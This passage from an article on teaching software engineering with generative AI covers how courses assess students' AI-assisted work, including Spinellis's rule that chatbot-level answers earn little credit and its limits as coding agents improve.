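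The apps were generally larger and more ambitious than in previous years. AI may have helped, but earlier students had only two weeks and a fixed specification, so the extra time and freedom could explain much of the improvement. All 12 students who answered a survey had used AI and wanted future assessments to allow it. Clift and Petrovska think students probably practised less of the core material, which the course tested separately in weekly labs and a supervised test.

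The students also had to mark which code came from AI. One complained that recording this line by line was more work than writing the code in the usual way. Kästner's course avoids the problem by not asking students to mark AI code, and instead uses the conversations to assess what they understand.

Another approach is to raise the standard. In *The perils of GenAI student submissions*, Spinellis tells software engineering students that an answer a chatbot could have given will earn very little credit. In one question, students must explain how the developers of Eclipse, a large programming tool, benefit from managing changes to their code systematically. ChatGPT listed ten benefits that were mostly correct but generic, such as easier collaboration. Spinellis expects students to support such claims with data, for example by counting the project's contributors and monthly changes, or by examining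 why developers reversed some changes.

Marking also takes more care, because a polished answer can hide basic mistakes. One team presented an AI-generated diagram of how JUnit, a Java testing tool, prepares new releases. It looked convincing, but it didn't show what happens when a test fails, and it included a decision about whether to test at all. The student who presented it had assumed it was correct.

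Spinellis argues that this rule keeps working as AI improves because students always have to stay one step ahead of it. Staying ahead was easier when the comparison was GPT-4o. A coding agent can now download Eclipse's history, count the changes and draw the graphs, so the data are no longer evidence that a student did the analysis. The rule also doesn't suit beginners, who have to practise things that a chatbot can already do. A first-year student who completes an exercise by writing a correct sorting function without help would get almost no marks for it under this rule.
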